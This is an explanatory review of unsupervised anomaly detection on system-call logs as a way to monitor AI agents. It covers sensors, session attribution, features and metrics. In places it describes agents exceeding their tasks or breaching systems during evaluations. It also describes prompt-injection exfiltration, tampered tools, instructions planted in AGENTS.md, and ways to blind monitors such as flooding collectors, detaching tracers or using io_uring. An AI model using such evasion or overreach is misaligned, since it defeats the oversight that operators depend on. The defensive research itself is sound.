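# Unsupervised anomaly detection on system event logs for AI agents

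## Agents, host events and anomaly detection

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as a shell, a file reader or a web client. Each request to a tool is a tool call, which the software around the model records. The tools run on an ordinary computer, so a tool call usually also causes activity in the operating system, such as starting a process, opening files or making a network connection. Programs do these things through system calls, which are requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system. A machine's host events are its system calls and its process, file and network events, and the software that records them is a sensor.

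Unsupervised anomaly detection on host events builds a model of normal activity, the baseline, from records of those events and flags whatever departs far enough from it. The method needs no examples of attacks, which makes it attractive for agents, because no one has a full list of what a misdirected agent might do, while records of ordinary work accumulate as agents run. However, an agent's ordinary work varies a great deal, and much of the evidence for the method comes from servers and desktop programs, which vary less.

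Anomaly detection on host events is much older than AI agents. Glass-Vanderlan, Iannacone and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Intrusion Detection Systems Leveraging Host Data*, date intrusion detection to a 1972 US Air Force report by James Anderson, who in 1980 turned to automating the search for abnormal behaviour in a system's audit data. In 1985 Dorothy Denning and Peter Neumann developed a real-time detector that used expert-written rules. Denning's "An Intrusion-Detection Model" (1987) set out the general approach of keeping a statistical profile of each user's normal behaviour and treating a marked departure as a possible break-in. In the 1990s Stephanie Forrest's experiments applied the method to programs' system calls instead of users' behaviour, and Hofmeyr (1998) reported that short sequences of calls distinguish normal from abnormal runs of several common UNIX programs.

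Substantial work on agents began in 2025. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) described a sensor that links an agent's exchanges with its language model to the kernel events that follow. Two months later, *TraceAegis* (2025) applied anomaly detection to the sequence of an agent's tool calls, to detect calls that are out of their expected order or do not fit together in meaning. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found 90 studies of agents' execution records from 2024 to August 2026. Part of the present interest comes from security incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the model repository Hugging Face during a security evaluation, as the evaluation group METR reported the following month. Anthropic also disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations in misconfigured tests.

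### From a request to system calls

Anthropic's documentation for the Agent SDK, a kit for building programs on its coding agent Claude Code, gives an example of a session, which is one run of an agent on one task. The user types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". The model calls the shell tool to run `npm test`, and three tests fail. It reads `auth.ts` and the matching test file, edits `auth.ts` and runs the tests again, and they pass. It then reports the fix in a sentence, and the session ends. The agent software logs each of the five tool calls with its result, then logs the final text, the cost and a session identifier.

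Running `npm test` produces many more events in the operating system. The agent software starts a shell through two system calls to the kernel, one that creates a process and another, `execve`, that loads the shell into it. The shell starts npm in the same way, and npm starts the test runner, which opens and reads the source files and sends its output back to the agent software. The table shows what a log at each layer would typically contain.

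| Layer | What happens in the example | What the log holds |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The user asks for a fix | The wording of the prompt, the session identifier |
| Tool call | The model asks the shell tool to run `npm test` | Tool name, argument, returned text (three failures) |
| Process | A shell starts npm, which starts the test runner | Program path, command line, parent process, user, time |
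| System call | The test runner opens `auth.ts` and many library files | Name of the call, file path or address, return value, process number, time |

The lower layers produce far more data. King, Zhang and colleagues built Agent Cross-Layer Evidence (ACE), a collection of 4,047 agent sessions that pairs system calls with agent transcripts, for *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026). Their sensor recorded about 3,500 events per session while watching only 15 kinds of event.

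The lower record is large, but it does not include the reasons for an agent's actions. Zheng and colleagues point out that a system monitor cannot distinguish an agent writing a data-analysis script from a compromised agent writing a malicious one, because both appear as a process writing to a file. The upper record may include the model's plan, the inputs and results of each call, timings and permissions, although the survey of agent logs by Wang and colleagues finds that logging tools differ in which of these they keep. It can also miss actions, because a single shell command can launch a script whose actions are not recorded in the transcript.

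The same request can also leave different traces on different runs. In Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the request "fix the failing tests" might lead to six steps, including a search for the relevant source files, which the four-turn example lacks. *AgentLoupe* (2026), which presents another sensor for agents, claims more generally that one request expands into a different and unpredictable set of system actions on each run. It also notes that an agent can leave an entry in the system's task scheduler that runs long after the agent process has exited. A log that ends when the agent exits would miss any harm the entry causes.

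### How a session goes wrong

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a file or web page, and the model follows them as though the user had typed them. Zheng and colleagues tested this on a coding agent asked to build a C project. The project's README directed the agent to a web page with a hidden prompt. The agent then read `/etc/passwd`, the file that lists a machine's user accounts, and sent it to a collection server with a command that looked like a build step. The sensor captured the whole chain in 521 events. A second language model identified the attack from the linked trace, so the case shows that the attack left traces on the host, but not whether a baseline of normal behaviour would have caught them.

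The tool itself may be malicious. Many agents take tools from third-party packages through the Model Context Protocol, a standard by which a server lists its tools and the agent calls them. King and colleagues describe a tampered package that reads a credentials file, copies it to a hidden temporary file and sends it to an attacker, while still returning the answer the agent asked for. Nothing in the conversation looks wrong, but the host events include the read, the copy and the connection.

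Sometimes the user is the attacker and disguises a harmful request as a benign task. The transcript is then better evidence than the event log, because it contains the wording of the request, while the resulting commands may look like ordinary administration.

An agent can also exceed its task with no attacker involved. For example, an agent asked to fix a test might also change access rights or use a credential it happened to find. The three attacker models in ACE do not include this case, and little research examines it at the level of host events. The nearest treatment is a classification in *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026), which lists unauthorised tool calls, actions beyond assigned privileges and misuse of delegated credentials as "security anomalies", and connects them with agents that have more autonomy or privilege than the work requires. The survey uses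 "anomaly" for any event that disrupts a task or prevents its proper completion, so a hallucinated answer counts as an anomaly even if every host event is routine.

These four causes can look alike on the host. A shell command produces much the same system calls whether a poisoned file, a hostile prompt or a tampered tool led to it, so King and colleagues group their attacks by the action a sensor can observe. Host events can show that a credentials file was sent over the network, but working out who, if anyone, wanted it sent requires the transcript, since the agent may have overreached unprompted.

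### What counts as an anomaly

Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, define an anomaly as "an observation that deviates considerably from some concept of normality", and then make the definition exact. Let *x* be one observation, for example a list of counts that summarises a session, and let *p*⁺(*x*) be its probability density under normal behaviour. The anomalies are all observations for which

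*p*⁺(*x*) ≤ *τ*,

where *τ* is a small threshold. Nobody knows *p*⁺ for an agent, so a detector has to estimate it from recorded sessions. A common anomaly score is −log *p*(*x*), which rises as observations become rarer. To take a simple case with discrete probabilities and natural logarithms, a pattern with probability 0.02 scores 3.9 and a pattern with probability 0.00001 scores 11.5. Many detectors never compute a probability and score by distance or by reconstruction error instead, but the score does the same job of ranking observations from ordinary to strange.

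The definition assumes that most normal data fits into a small region of the space of possible observations, which Ruff and colleagues call the concentration assumption. A web server that answers the same few requests all day probably satisfies it. An agent with a shell can run any program on the machine, and the size of its normal region depends heavily on how narrow its tasks are.

Some events are anomalous on their own, such as a test run opening a password file. Others are anomalous only in context. For example, a connection to a package registry is routine during installation but odd while the agent is correcting a spelling mistake. A group anomaly is an unusual combination of ordinary events, so a detector that scores events one at a time cannot find it. An agent that reads a configuration file in one session and uploads a file in the next may be doing nothing unusual, but one that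 reads a configuration file and immediately uploads it may be stealing it.

### Training with and without labels

Detectors differ in what their makers know about the training data, and this matters at least as much as the choice of algorithm.

With unlabelled data, the maker records whatever the agents did and trains the detector on all of it, which may include attacks. Ruff and colleagues write the training distribution as a mixture, (1 − *η*)*P*⁺ + *ηP*⁻, in which *P*⁺ is normal behaviour, *P*⁻ is anomalous behaviour and *η* is the contamination rate. If *η* is 0.5%, then 10,000 recorded sessions contain about 50 bad ones, and the more alike those 50 are, the more they look like another kind of routine work. Glass-Vanderlan and colleagues warn that, in ordinary software, a detector trained on undiscovered attacks may later treat similar attacks as normal. Robust statistical methods, which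 discard outliers while fitting the baseline, reduce the problem.

Dataset makers who assume their data is benign set *η* to zero. How safe this assumption is depends on how they collected the data. Hofmeyr collected normal behaviour of UNIX programs in two ways, by deliberately exercising as many normal uses of a program as possible and by tracing it in a live user environment. A rough equivalent for an agent would be to run it on known tasks in a sealed container, or to record a month of production and assume the recording contains no anomalies. The sealed container gives cleaner data, but the resulting baseline may omit much of what real users ask for.

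Some authors call training on benign data alone "semi-supervised". Ruff and colleagues find that confusing and reserve the term for training on unlabelled data plus some labelled examples. They argue that in practice one can rarely be certain every training example is normal, and that from a modelling point of view the benign-only setting is effectively unsupervised, with less concern about contamination. A detector described as unsupervised may therefore have been trained on only benign data or on unlabelled data that may contain anomalies, and its results are hard to interpret without knowing which.

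A supervised detector learns the boundary between benign behaviour and attacks from labelled examples of both. This is easier when the labelled attacks resemble future ones. Ruff and colleagues doubt that they often do, because anything that is not normal counts as an anomaly and no sample of past attacks represents that whole class. Labelling also requires deciding what counts as an attack. In ACE, a session is malicious only if someone planted an attack and the evidence shows that it took effect.

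Detection with hand-written attack signatures is similar to supervised detection, but older and more rigid. In their survey of ordinary host software, Glass-Vanderlan and colleagues report that signatures produce few false alarms but miss many attacks, particularly new ones, while anomaly detectors can find new attacks but raise more false alarms.

### Anomalies and harm

An anomaly need not be harmful. Zheng and colleagues watched a research agent call a web search tool with the wrong arguments, receive an error and repeat the same call many times. The session was abnormal and wasted money, but it was not an attack. Similarly, if a team switches its agents to a new test framework, every session departs from the old baseline at once. Some authors reserve the word "novelty" for such cases, where normal behavior itself has changed, and "outlier" for rare but normal events. Ruff and colleagues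 note that the methods for detecting both are essentially the same. An analyst therefore cannot distinguish a new test framework from an intruder by the anomaly score alone.

Harmful behaviour also need not be anomalous. On the system-call features that best separate malicious from benign agent sessions in ACE, the median malicious session matches the median benign one, and the two classes differ only in roughly the top tenth of values. One attack in the collection manipulates the text that an agent retrieves, and King and colleagues conclude that it has no distinctive system-call footprint. A baseline of host events can flag a harmful act only if the act changes those events by more than benign sessions already differ from one another. Agents' normal behaviour varies widely, which makes attacks easier to hide.

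Unsupervised detection assumes that harmful sessions tend to be improbable. This is reasonable for an attacker who has to open unusual files or contact unusual addresses, but it is a poor assumption for an agent with broad permissions, whose harmful act may be a routine command run on the wrong target.

### Measuring a detector

Suppose a detector scores 10,000 sessions, 50 of which contain an attack, and raises an alert whenever a session's score passes a threshold. The counts below are invented for illustration.

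| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Benign | 199 | 9,751 | 9,950 |
| Total | 239 | 9,761 | 10,000 |

Prevalence is the share of sessions that contain an attack, here 50 in 10,000, or 0.5%. Recall is the share of attacks that the detector flags, 40 of 50, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of benign sessions it flags, 199 of 9,950, or 2%. Precision is the share of alerts that are real attacks, 40 of 239, or about 17%, so about five in six alerts are false even though the detector's recall and false positive rate look respectable.

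The cause is the prevalence. With recall *r*, false positive rate *f* and prevalence *π*,

precision = *rπ* / (*rπ* + *f*(1 − *π*)).

Test collections usually contain a far higher share of attacks than real use does. The counts by attack type in ACE add up to 1,358 malicious sessions out of 4,047, about one in three. At that prevalence, the detector in the table would reach a precision of about 95% with the same recall and false positive rate. Precision measured on a test collection therefore means little until it is recalculated for the prevalence expected in use.

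Researchers often avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign session, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. If two attacks score 7 and 4 and three benign sessions score 1, 2 and 5, the attack scores higher in five of the six pairs, and the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. The AUROC does not depend on how common attacks are, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors. But it averages over every threshold, including those that would flag half of all benign sessions, so a detector with a good AUROC can still have poor recall at the low false positive rates an operator could tolerate.

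All these figures depend on whether evaluators count sessions or windows. King and colleagues score whole sessions, since an attack label makes sense only at that level. Other detectors score windows, which are stretches of consecutive events. A session of 3,500 events contains 35 windows of 100 events. If each benign window independently has a 1% chance of a false alarm, about 30% of benign sessions of this length (1 − 0.99³⁵) produce at least one false alarm.

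## Recording an agent's activity on the host

When the test runner in the earlier example opens `auth.ts`, it passes the kernel a call number and arguments. The kernel's code has fixed points, called hooks, where a sensor can attach its own routine. One hook fires when the call enters the kernel and gives the sensor the arguments. Another fires when the call returns and gives it the result, which is a file number if the call succeeded and an error code if it failed. The sensor adds the time, the process number and, in most designs, the parent process and the user. It puts the record in a buffer, and a separate program copies the buffer to a log.

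Many system call arguments are only pointers into the program's memory, and a sensor that waits too long can no longer retrieve the values they point to. The sensor in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026), which monitors machine-learning models rather than agents, therefore copies the values while still inside the kernel. For a network connection, it keeps the address type, IP address and port. The call's result matters too, because a failed call may have done nothing. An agent that tries to open a password file and gets "permission denied" has not read it, but a log from entry hooks alone would not show the failure. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a sensor for agents, records a read or write only if it moved at least one byte.

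An example log from King and colleagues contains these four records of the theft of a credentials file. Times are in seconds, measured from the same whole second.

| Time | Call | Arguments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.514102 | `openat` | `/home/user/.aws/credentials`, read only | File number 3 |
| 0.514518 | `read` | File 3, up to 8,192 bytes | 412 bytes |
| 0.518904 | `connect` | Socket 7, address 203.0.113.42, port 443 | 0 (success) |
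| 0.519441 | `sendto` | Socket 7, 512 bytes | 512 bytes |

The theft takes 5.3 milliseconds. The `read` record identifies the file only as file descriptor 3, so a detector has to get the file's name from the earlier `openat` record. If the sensor loses that record, the detector can't tell which file the 412 bytes came from.

ACE's sensor records 15 system calls, which cover starting and ending processes, opening, reading, writing and deleting files, and network traffic. It does not record renaming a file or changing its permissions. If an agent runs the `chmod` command, the sensor still records the command starting, but if a script changes permissions without running `chmod`, the sensor does not record the change. Nitro, the logger that Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025) describe in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, monitors 68 calls on servers.

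### Four kinds of sensor

| Sensor | How it obtains events | Coverage | Under heavy load |
|---|---|---|---|
| strace | Pauses the program at each call | Any system call in one process tree | The program slows down |
| Linux audit | Compares calls with an administrator's rules | The whole machine | The buffer can overflow and lose records |
| eBPF | Runs small checked programs at hooks | The whole machine, including functions inside ordinary programs | The buffer can overflow, though good designs lose little |
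| Event Tracing for Windows | Collects events that Windows components publish | Mainly process, file, registry and network events | Buffers can overflow and lose events |

strace uses `ptrace`, the interface that debuggers use. Because the program waits while strace writes each record, it cannot outrun the log. That suits an experiment like ACE, but the pauses are expensive on a busy machine. A process can also have only one tracer, so an agent that tries to run a debugger under strace will find that the debugger fails.

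The Linux audit system lets a program continue without waiting for its records to be stored. *Ellipsis* (2022), a paper on real-time computers, describes how the kernel puts a record of each system call that matches an audit rule in a buffer, then returns control to the program. Two background processes, `kauditd` and `auditd`, move the records out for storage. If records arrive faster than these processes can clear them, the buffer overflows.

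eBPF lets an administrator load small programs into a running Linux kernel. Before the kernel accepts one, a verifier checks that it will finish and that it touches only memory it may use. The checks impose tight limits, including a stack of 512 bytes, so most eBPF sensors do simple filtering in the kernel and leave the analysis to an ordinary program. Filtering early saves work, since the sensor can discard events from unrelated processes before it copies anything.

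There is less evidence about recording agents on Windows. *Are we there yet?* (2023) measured three Linux collectors but left out Event Tracing for Windows. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, studied agents on Windows using periodic scans of the machine's state instead of an event stream. A scan took about 154 milliseconds, but only about one in three detected an agent that worked intermittently, and the scans missed agents inside WSL 2, the Linux environment that runs within Windows. The test used synthetic agents on one workstation. Such scans can help list which agents are present, but they don't provide the sequence of events that an anomaly detector needs.

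### Cost and lost events on servers

Published measurements of logging overhead on ordinary server software vary widely. *Are we there yet?* found that collectors added up to 821% overhead to the web server Nginx on single-core machines, and that the overhead fell as the number of cores rose. *APTSHIELD* (2021) reported that turning on Linux audit on an eight-core machine lowered a general benchmark score by only about 0.3%. The number of cores probably explains part of the gap, because on a single core the server and the logger compete for the same processor. The workload and which calls are recorded also matter.

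Losing events is a more serious problem for a detector than slowing the machine. Zhao and colleagues ran seven stress tests on a server with 36 logical cores. A logger built on Linux audit lost between 31% and 98% of its log data. eAudit, an eBPF logger by Sekar, Kimm and Aich, lost at most 5%, and Nitro, which also uses eBPF, lost at most about 2%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Linux audit because the logger built on it also signs its records cryptographically. When Zhao and colleagues added signing to eAudit, its losses rose to between 10% and 52%. In the test closest to a coding agent's work, compiling the Linux kernel, the audit-based logger lost 31% of its data, while eAudit and Nitro lost none.

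An attacker can also deliberately make a collector drop events. *Auditing Frameworks Need Resource Isolation* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) showed that a process without administrator rights can produce so many events that Sysdig, a widely used collector, drops up to 90% of the data. An agent with a shell could probably do the same with a short loop. A detector should therefore receive the collector's count of dropped events along with the log, because otherwise a gap looks like a quiet period.

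### Which events belong to which session

One machine may run several agents, a web server and a user's text editor, and a sensor that watches the whole machine receives all their events in one stream. Attribution means deciding which events belong to which agent session. If events are misattributed, the baseline includes other programs' behaviour as if it were the agent's, and an attack may be recorded in the wrong session's log.

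The simplest method follows the process tree. The sensor starts from the agent's main process and adds every child that a `fork` or `clone` call creates. This works for the shell, npm and the test runner, but not when the agent has a background service act for it. If the agent starts a container through Docker, for example, Docker's service creates the process, which is therefore not a descendant of the agent. Linux also reuses process numbers, so a sensor that identifies processes by number has to remove each number from its list promptly when the process exits.

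A control group is a set of processes that the kernel manages together, usually to limit their memory and processor time. Child processes start in their parent's group and stay in it when the parent exits, so if a launcher gives each session its own group, the sensor can use the group to label that session's events. But a process with enough privileges can move to another group.

A PID namespace gives a group of processes their own process IDs and hides outside processes from them. Each container normally has its own PID namespace, and a process inside the namespace cannot have a descendant outside it. *BEACON* (2025), a tool for writing security policies for ordinary containers, uses namespaces to tell which calls come from a container. Its eBPF program records the container's namespaces at startup and ignores calls from any others.

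ACE combines a process tree with a namespace. Each session runs in its own container, and one copy of strace follows that container's process tree and writes to a log inside the container. King and colleagues tested this in 10 trials, each with three concurrent sessions. Each session ran a script that put a unique tag into its command lines, file paths and written data, so a tag in the wrong log would reveal a mistake. The 30 logs held 8,240 events from 450 processes, and no log contained another session's tag. Only 720 log lines carried a tag, but a separate monitor read the processes' control groups 20 times a second and also placed every process in the right container.

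The result is convincing for this arrangement, though the sessions ran scripts instead of agents and averaged about 275 events, far fewer than a typical ACE session. The test also checked only for foreign events in a log, not for missing events that belonged there.

King and colleagues leave three cases open. An agent started on a shared host without a container or other wrapper has no clear boundary around its processes. A long-running agent service may have started before the sensor, which then has to reconstruct the process tree from the system's current state, and the test did not cover this. An agent inside an editor or desktop application is a child of a program that a person is also using, so the agent's commands and the person's may have the same ancestors. Canale and Soulis describe a related difficulty. An agent that edits files within its own process starts no shell, so a sensor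 that logs only new processes does not record the edits.

### What the agent meant

Even perfect attribution does not explain why an agent acted. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a proposed specification for controlling agents' actions, states that kernel monitoring by itself can enforce fixed rules about addresses, file paths and system calls, but cannot determine whether an action matches what the user wanted.

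Sysdig, which makes the collector of the same name, reports about seven processes at the kernel level for every action in an agent's own log. The figure comes from a product announcement, Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents*, which does not explain how Sysdig counted. It is plausible for coding agents, whose commands often start other commands, but it comes from a vendor and is no substitute for a measurement.

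AgentSight, the sensor by Zheng and colleagues, reads the traffic between an agent and its model to try to recover the missing reasons for the agent's actions. This traffic is encrypted on the network, so AgentSight attaches eBPF programs to the encryption library's `SSL_write` and `SSL_read` functions, which handle the text before it is encrypted and after it is decrypted. Another eBPF program records process starts, file opens and connections. An ordinary program then joins the two streams using process ancestry, timing and shared text. It looks for system events within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model response, and for file names, addresses or commands that appear in both the response and a later system call.

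Suppose a model response contains the command `npm test`, and a child of the agent starts that command 50 milliseconds later. All three clues link the command to the response. If the tests run for a minute, most of their file opens fall outside the time window, and only ancestry links them to the response. If two agents under the same parent receive responses at almost the same moment, ancestry and timing may both be ambiguous. Zheng and colleagues do not report how often the joining is wrong.

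They do report three case studies with real agents. In the prompt injection described earlier, joining reduced the 521 events to 37 before the second language model read them. The second model also traced the research agent's repeated searches to a persistent tool error. In the remaining case, six coding agents worked on one repository, and 3,153 events were left after joining. The agents sometimes blocked one another by locking the same files, a delay that would be hard to notice in any one agent's transcript. These cases show that joined records help explain incidents, but they cannot show how many ordinary sessions the second model would wrongly call attacks.

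### Following files between processes

Timing and ancestry both fail when one process writes a file and an unrelated process acts on it later. Agent-Warden handles this by giving every process and file a mark *τ*, which is 1 if the process or file has a link to the agent and 0 if it does not. When an event can carry influence from *u* to *v*, the sensor updates the mark of *v*:

*τ*(*v*) ← *τ*(*v*) or *τ*(*u*).

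Four kinds of event pass on a mark. A new process gets its parent's mark, a file gets the mark of a process that writes to it, a process gets the mark of a file it reads, and a parent gets the mark of a child that exits. A renamed file keeps its mark.

Cui and colleagues tested the rules with a prepared task. A script started by an agent wrote a temporary file and renamed it, and an unrelated script on the host later triggered a read of the file. Langfuse, which logs agents at the application level, did not record the later read. Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain in all 30 runs for each of its two ways of storing marks, on each of two machines. The task was designed to exercise the rules, so this result shows that the software works as intended, but it is weaker evidence of how accurate the marks would be during an agent's ordinary work.

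The rules mark too much by design. A parent takes its child's mark even if it never uses the child's output, and a mark lasts as long as the process or file remains in memory. If an agent edits the startup file that every shell reads, each new shell the user opens will carry the agent's mark. The kernel may drop its in-memory record of a file, and the mark with it, when memory is short, and a restart removes all marks.

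*AgentLoupe* replaces the yes-or-no mark with a label for the model exchange that led to an action, and passes labels through network sockets as well as files. Each independent prompt starts a new label, which limits how far each label spreads. In one test, the system's scheduler started a remote shell, and AgentLoupe traced it to the exchange in which the agent had scheduled it. In another, an agent in one session planted an instruction in `AGENTS.md`, a file that coding agents read for guidance, and an agent in a later session followed it. AgentLoupe linked the two sessions through the file. The evaluation consists of these two cases, and the paper acknowledges that the labels' error rates are unknown.

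### Cost on agents

Zheng and colleagues measured how AgentSight affected Claude Code's completion time, with three runs per task. *AgentLoupe* repeated similar tasks over five runs, on a different machine with a newer version of Claude Code.

| Task | AgentSight (Zheng and colleagues) | AgentSight (*AgentLoupe*) | AgentLoupe (*AgentLoupe*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
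| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Compiling | 0.4% | 1.7% | 7.7% |

The two averages for AgentSight are both about 2.9%, but the results for individual tasks differ more. Model response times and the number of steps an agent takes vary from run to run, so differences of a percentage point or two mean little. The compiling task even finished 0.1% faster with AgentLoupe running and its labels switched off than with no sensor.

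Agent-Warden added between 0.2% and 3.5% to running time and between 0.6% and 3.7% to the kernel's processor time. These figures come from a synthetic workload that repeated process creation, file access and renaming 1,000 times, without the model delays that would make the sensor's overhead a smaller share of running time. On this evidence, an eBPF sensor's overhead is low enough to leave it running on most agent machines.

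### Trust and missing content

All these sensors rely on the kernel to report events correctly. Cui and colleagues assume that the kernel, the eBPF system and the program that loads their sensor are sound, and that the agent has not gained kernel privileges. An agent running as the machine's administrator may be able to switch the sensor off.

ACE's arrangement is more exposed to tampering because strace runs in the same container as the agent. The container needs permission to use `ptrace`, and a malicious agent could in principle use the same permission to detach the tracer. The attempt would appear in the log, since `ptrace` is one of the 15 recorded calls, but the features King and colleagues compute from the log don't reflect it.

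The stored log also needs protection, because an attacker who gains administrator rights can edit the records of the break-in. Nitro, a system by Zhao and colleagues, signs each record inside the kernel as the system call happens, before the attacker has those rights, so an auditor can later detect the change. Signing cannot recover deleted records. Slack's *Syscall auditing at scale* describes a simpler precaution for servers, which is to send every event to another machine immediately.

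Some activity bypasses a sensor's hooks. Agent-Warden does not record network traffic, files that a program maps into memory and reads without `read` calls, or requests made through `io_uring`, a Linux interface that lets a program queue many operations without a separate system call for each.

Host events also contain very little of what an agent reads. Most sensors record a file's name and the number of bytes, but not the text. ACE's strace is a partial exception, as it keeps up to 256 bytes from each read or write. That can be enough to copy a password into the log, which then needs as much protection as the password file, but it would miss an injected instruction halfway down a long README. Text from an encrypted web page appears in system calls only as ciphertext. If a tool runs on the model provider's servers, as some web search tools do, the host records only the encrypted connection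 to the provider.

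## Turning events into features

A sensor's log is a long list of names, paths, times and numbers, which most detectors cannot score directly. They need a feature vector, a fixed-length list of numbers in which each position means the same thing for every case. The choice of features limits what any detector can find, because it can use only the information the vector retains.

Two invented traces show what each choice keeps and loses:

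- **Normal trace:** `execve, openat, read, close, openat, read, close, write, close`
- **New trace:** `execve, openat, read, close, socket, connect, sendto, close`

In the normal trace, a program starts, reads two files and writes some output, as a test runner might. In the new trace, a program reads one file and sends data over the network. This program could be stealing data or could be a test runner reporting its results to a server.

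### The unit and the window

One vector can describe a process, a stretch of time or a whole session. In *Using Text Categorization Techniques for Intrusion Detection*, Liao and Vemuri (2002) turned each process in a set of audit records from ordinary computers into a vector of system call frequencies. They compared the vectors directly, so they did not need a separate profile for every program.

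For an agent, a single process is often too small a unit to compute features over. If an agent runs `cat` on a credentials file and pipes the output to `curl`, one process reads the file and another opens the connection, but a session vector covers both. ACE's sessions have a median length of 8.8 seconds, so waiting for each one to finish adds little delay. If an agent works for hours, the harm may be done long before the session ends, and one small theft would hardly change the session's totals.

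Windows are a compromise between the two. A designer can fix a window's length in events or in seconds. Windows fixed in seconds suit a server with steady traffic better than an agent, which may cause almost no events while the model generates a reply and thousands once a build starts. Either kind of window can split an attack. If a detector cuts the new trace into two windows of four events, the read and the transmission fall in different windows. The first window is `execve, openat, read, close`, which is also how the normal trace begins, and the second is `socket, connect, sendto, close`.

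Overlapping windows reduce this problem. If a window of *n* events moves forward one event at a time, a trace of *L* events produces *L* − *n* + 1 windows. With *n* = 3, the normal trace produces seven windows and the new trace produces six.

The best window length depends on the data. Suppose a program writes a file, closes it and opens another, making the calls `write, close, openat`. If both adjacent pairs occur in the normal trace but the triple does not, windows of length 3 reveal the new sequence and windows of length 2 miss it. In early experiments on UNIX programs, six was the shortest length that found every anomaly, and Tan and Maxion (2002), in *Why 6?*, investigated the limits of the detector that used it. A window reveals a new sequence only if it is at least as long as that sequence, so six reflects the programs and attacks in those experiments, and there is no reason to expect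 it to suit agents. Eskin, Lee and Stolfo, in *Modeling System Calls for Intrusion Detection with Dynamic Window Sizes*, let the length vary instead.

Windows also capture chance differences in event order caused by scheduling. *NLP Methods in Host-based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Sworna, Mousavi and Babar, 2022), a review of detectors for ordinary hosts, gives the example of a program whose threads handle two files at once. One run may produce `open, read, write, open, read, write` and the next `open, open, read, write, read, write`. A detector trained only on the first order may flag the second.

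In *A Resource-Aware Behavior Reconstruction and Hierarchical Semantic Learning Framework*, Tao, Tang and colleagues (2026) regroup system calls by the file, pipe or socket they act on before extracting short sequences. On ordinary Linux hosts, this cut the number of distinct sequence features by about 75%, partly because each kind of resource accepts only some of the calls. For example, 100 possible calls can form 100³, or 1,000,000, sequences of length 3. If there are four kinds of resource and each accepts only 30 of the calls, there are at most 4 × 30³, or 108,000. Tao and colleagues then trained a supervised detector, so their accuracy figures don't measure how much regrouping would help an unsupervised one. Agents often run several processes at once, so calls from different processes are probably interleaved in their traces too.

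### Counts, rates and short sequences

The simplest vector counts each call. Dividing by the total gives rates, which remove the effect of length.

| Call | Normal: count | Normal: rate | New: count | New: rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `execve` | 1 | 0.111 | 1 | 0.125 |
| `openat` | 2 | 0.222 | 1 | 0.125 |
| `read` | 2 | 0.222 | 1 | 0.125 |
| `close` | 3 | 0.333 | 2 | 0.250 |
| `write` | 1 | 0.111 | 0 | 0 |
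| `socket` | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.125 |
| `connect` | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.125 |
| `sendto` | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.125 |
| Total | 9 | 1 | 8 | 1 |

Counts and rates both show the network activity, but neither keeps the order of events. If the program in the new trace sent its data before opening the file, its vector would be the same, even though it could not have been sending that file's contents. Rates also lose the amount of activity. A program that repeats the normal trace 10,000 times has the same rates as one that runs it once, so an attack that exhausts the machine with ordinary calls shows up in the counts but not in the rates.

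Counting needs a fixed vocabulary, which is easier to arrange for system calls than for words. Liao and Vemuri found fewer than 100 distinct calls in their data, whereas sorting documents by topic can involve more than 15,000 distinct words. But taking the vocabulary from the training data alone can be a serious mistake. If the normal trace were the only training data, the vector would have no place for `socket`, `connect` or `sendto`. The new trace would be reduced to one `execve`, one `openat`, one `read` and two `close` calls, losing the calls that matter most. The kernel's full list of calls is known in advance, so the vector can reserve a place for every call, including those absent from the training data.

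An n-gram is a sequence of *n* consecutive events. Counting n-grams instead of single calls keeps some of the order. The two traces contain ten distinct 3-grams.

| Sequence | Normal | New |
|---|---|---|
| `execve, openat, read` | 1 | 1 |
| `openat, read, close` | 2 | 1 |
| `read, close, openat` | 1 | 0 |
| `close, openat, read` | 1 | 0 |
| `read, close, write` | 1 | 0 |
| `close, write, close` | 1 | 0 |
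| `read, close, socket` | 0 | 1 |
| `close, socket, connect` | 0 | 1 |
| `socket, connect, sendto` | 0 | 1 |
| `connect, sendto, close` | 0 | 1 |

Four of the new trace's six sequences never occur in the normal trace, and sequence-matching detectors use this kind of difference. But no sequence of length 3 contains both the `read` and the `sendto`, because a sequence needs a length of at least 5 to include both.

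The number of possible sequences grows quickly with their length. Canzanese (2015) used a sensor that monitors 465 distinct calls in ordinary software, which allow 465³, or about 100 million, sequences of length 3. Any one trace contains only a tiny fraction of these, so programs store only the sequences that occur. Some detectors keep only the most frequent sequences, which risks discarding rare ones that may be evidence of an anomaly. An alternative with fewer possible features, described in the review by Sworna and colleagues, is to pair the first call in each window with each later call. With 465 calls and windows of length 3, there are 2 × 465², or about 430,000, possible pairs.

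### Weighting rare events

Some calls occur thousands of times in a trace and others once, so the common ones can dominate any comparison. Canzanese corrected for this with TF-IDF, a weighting borrowed from document search. For a call or sequence *t* in a trace *d*, the weight is

tf-idf(*t*, *d*) = tf(*t*, *d*) × ln(*N* / df(*t*)),

where tf(*t*, *d*) is the count or rate of *t* in *d*, *N* is the number of traces in the training collection and df(*t*) is the number of those traces that contain *t*.

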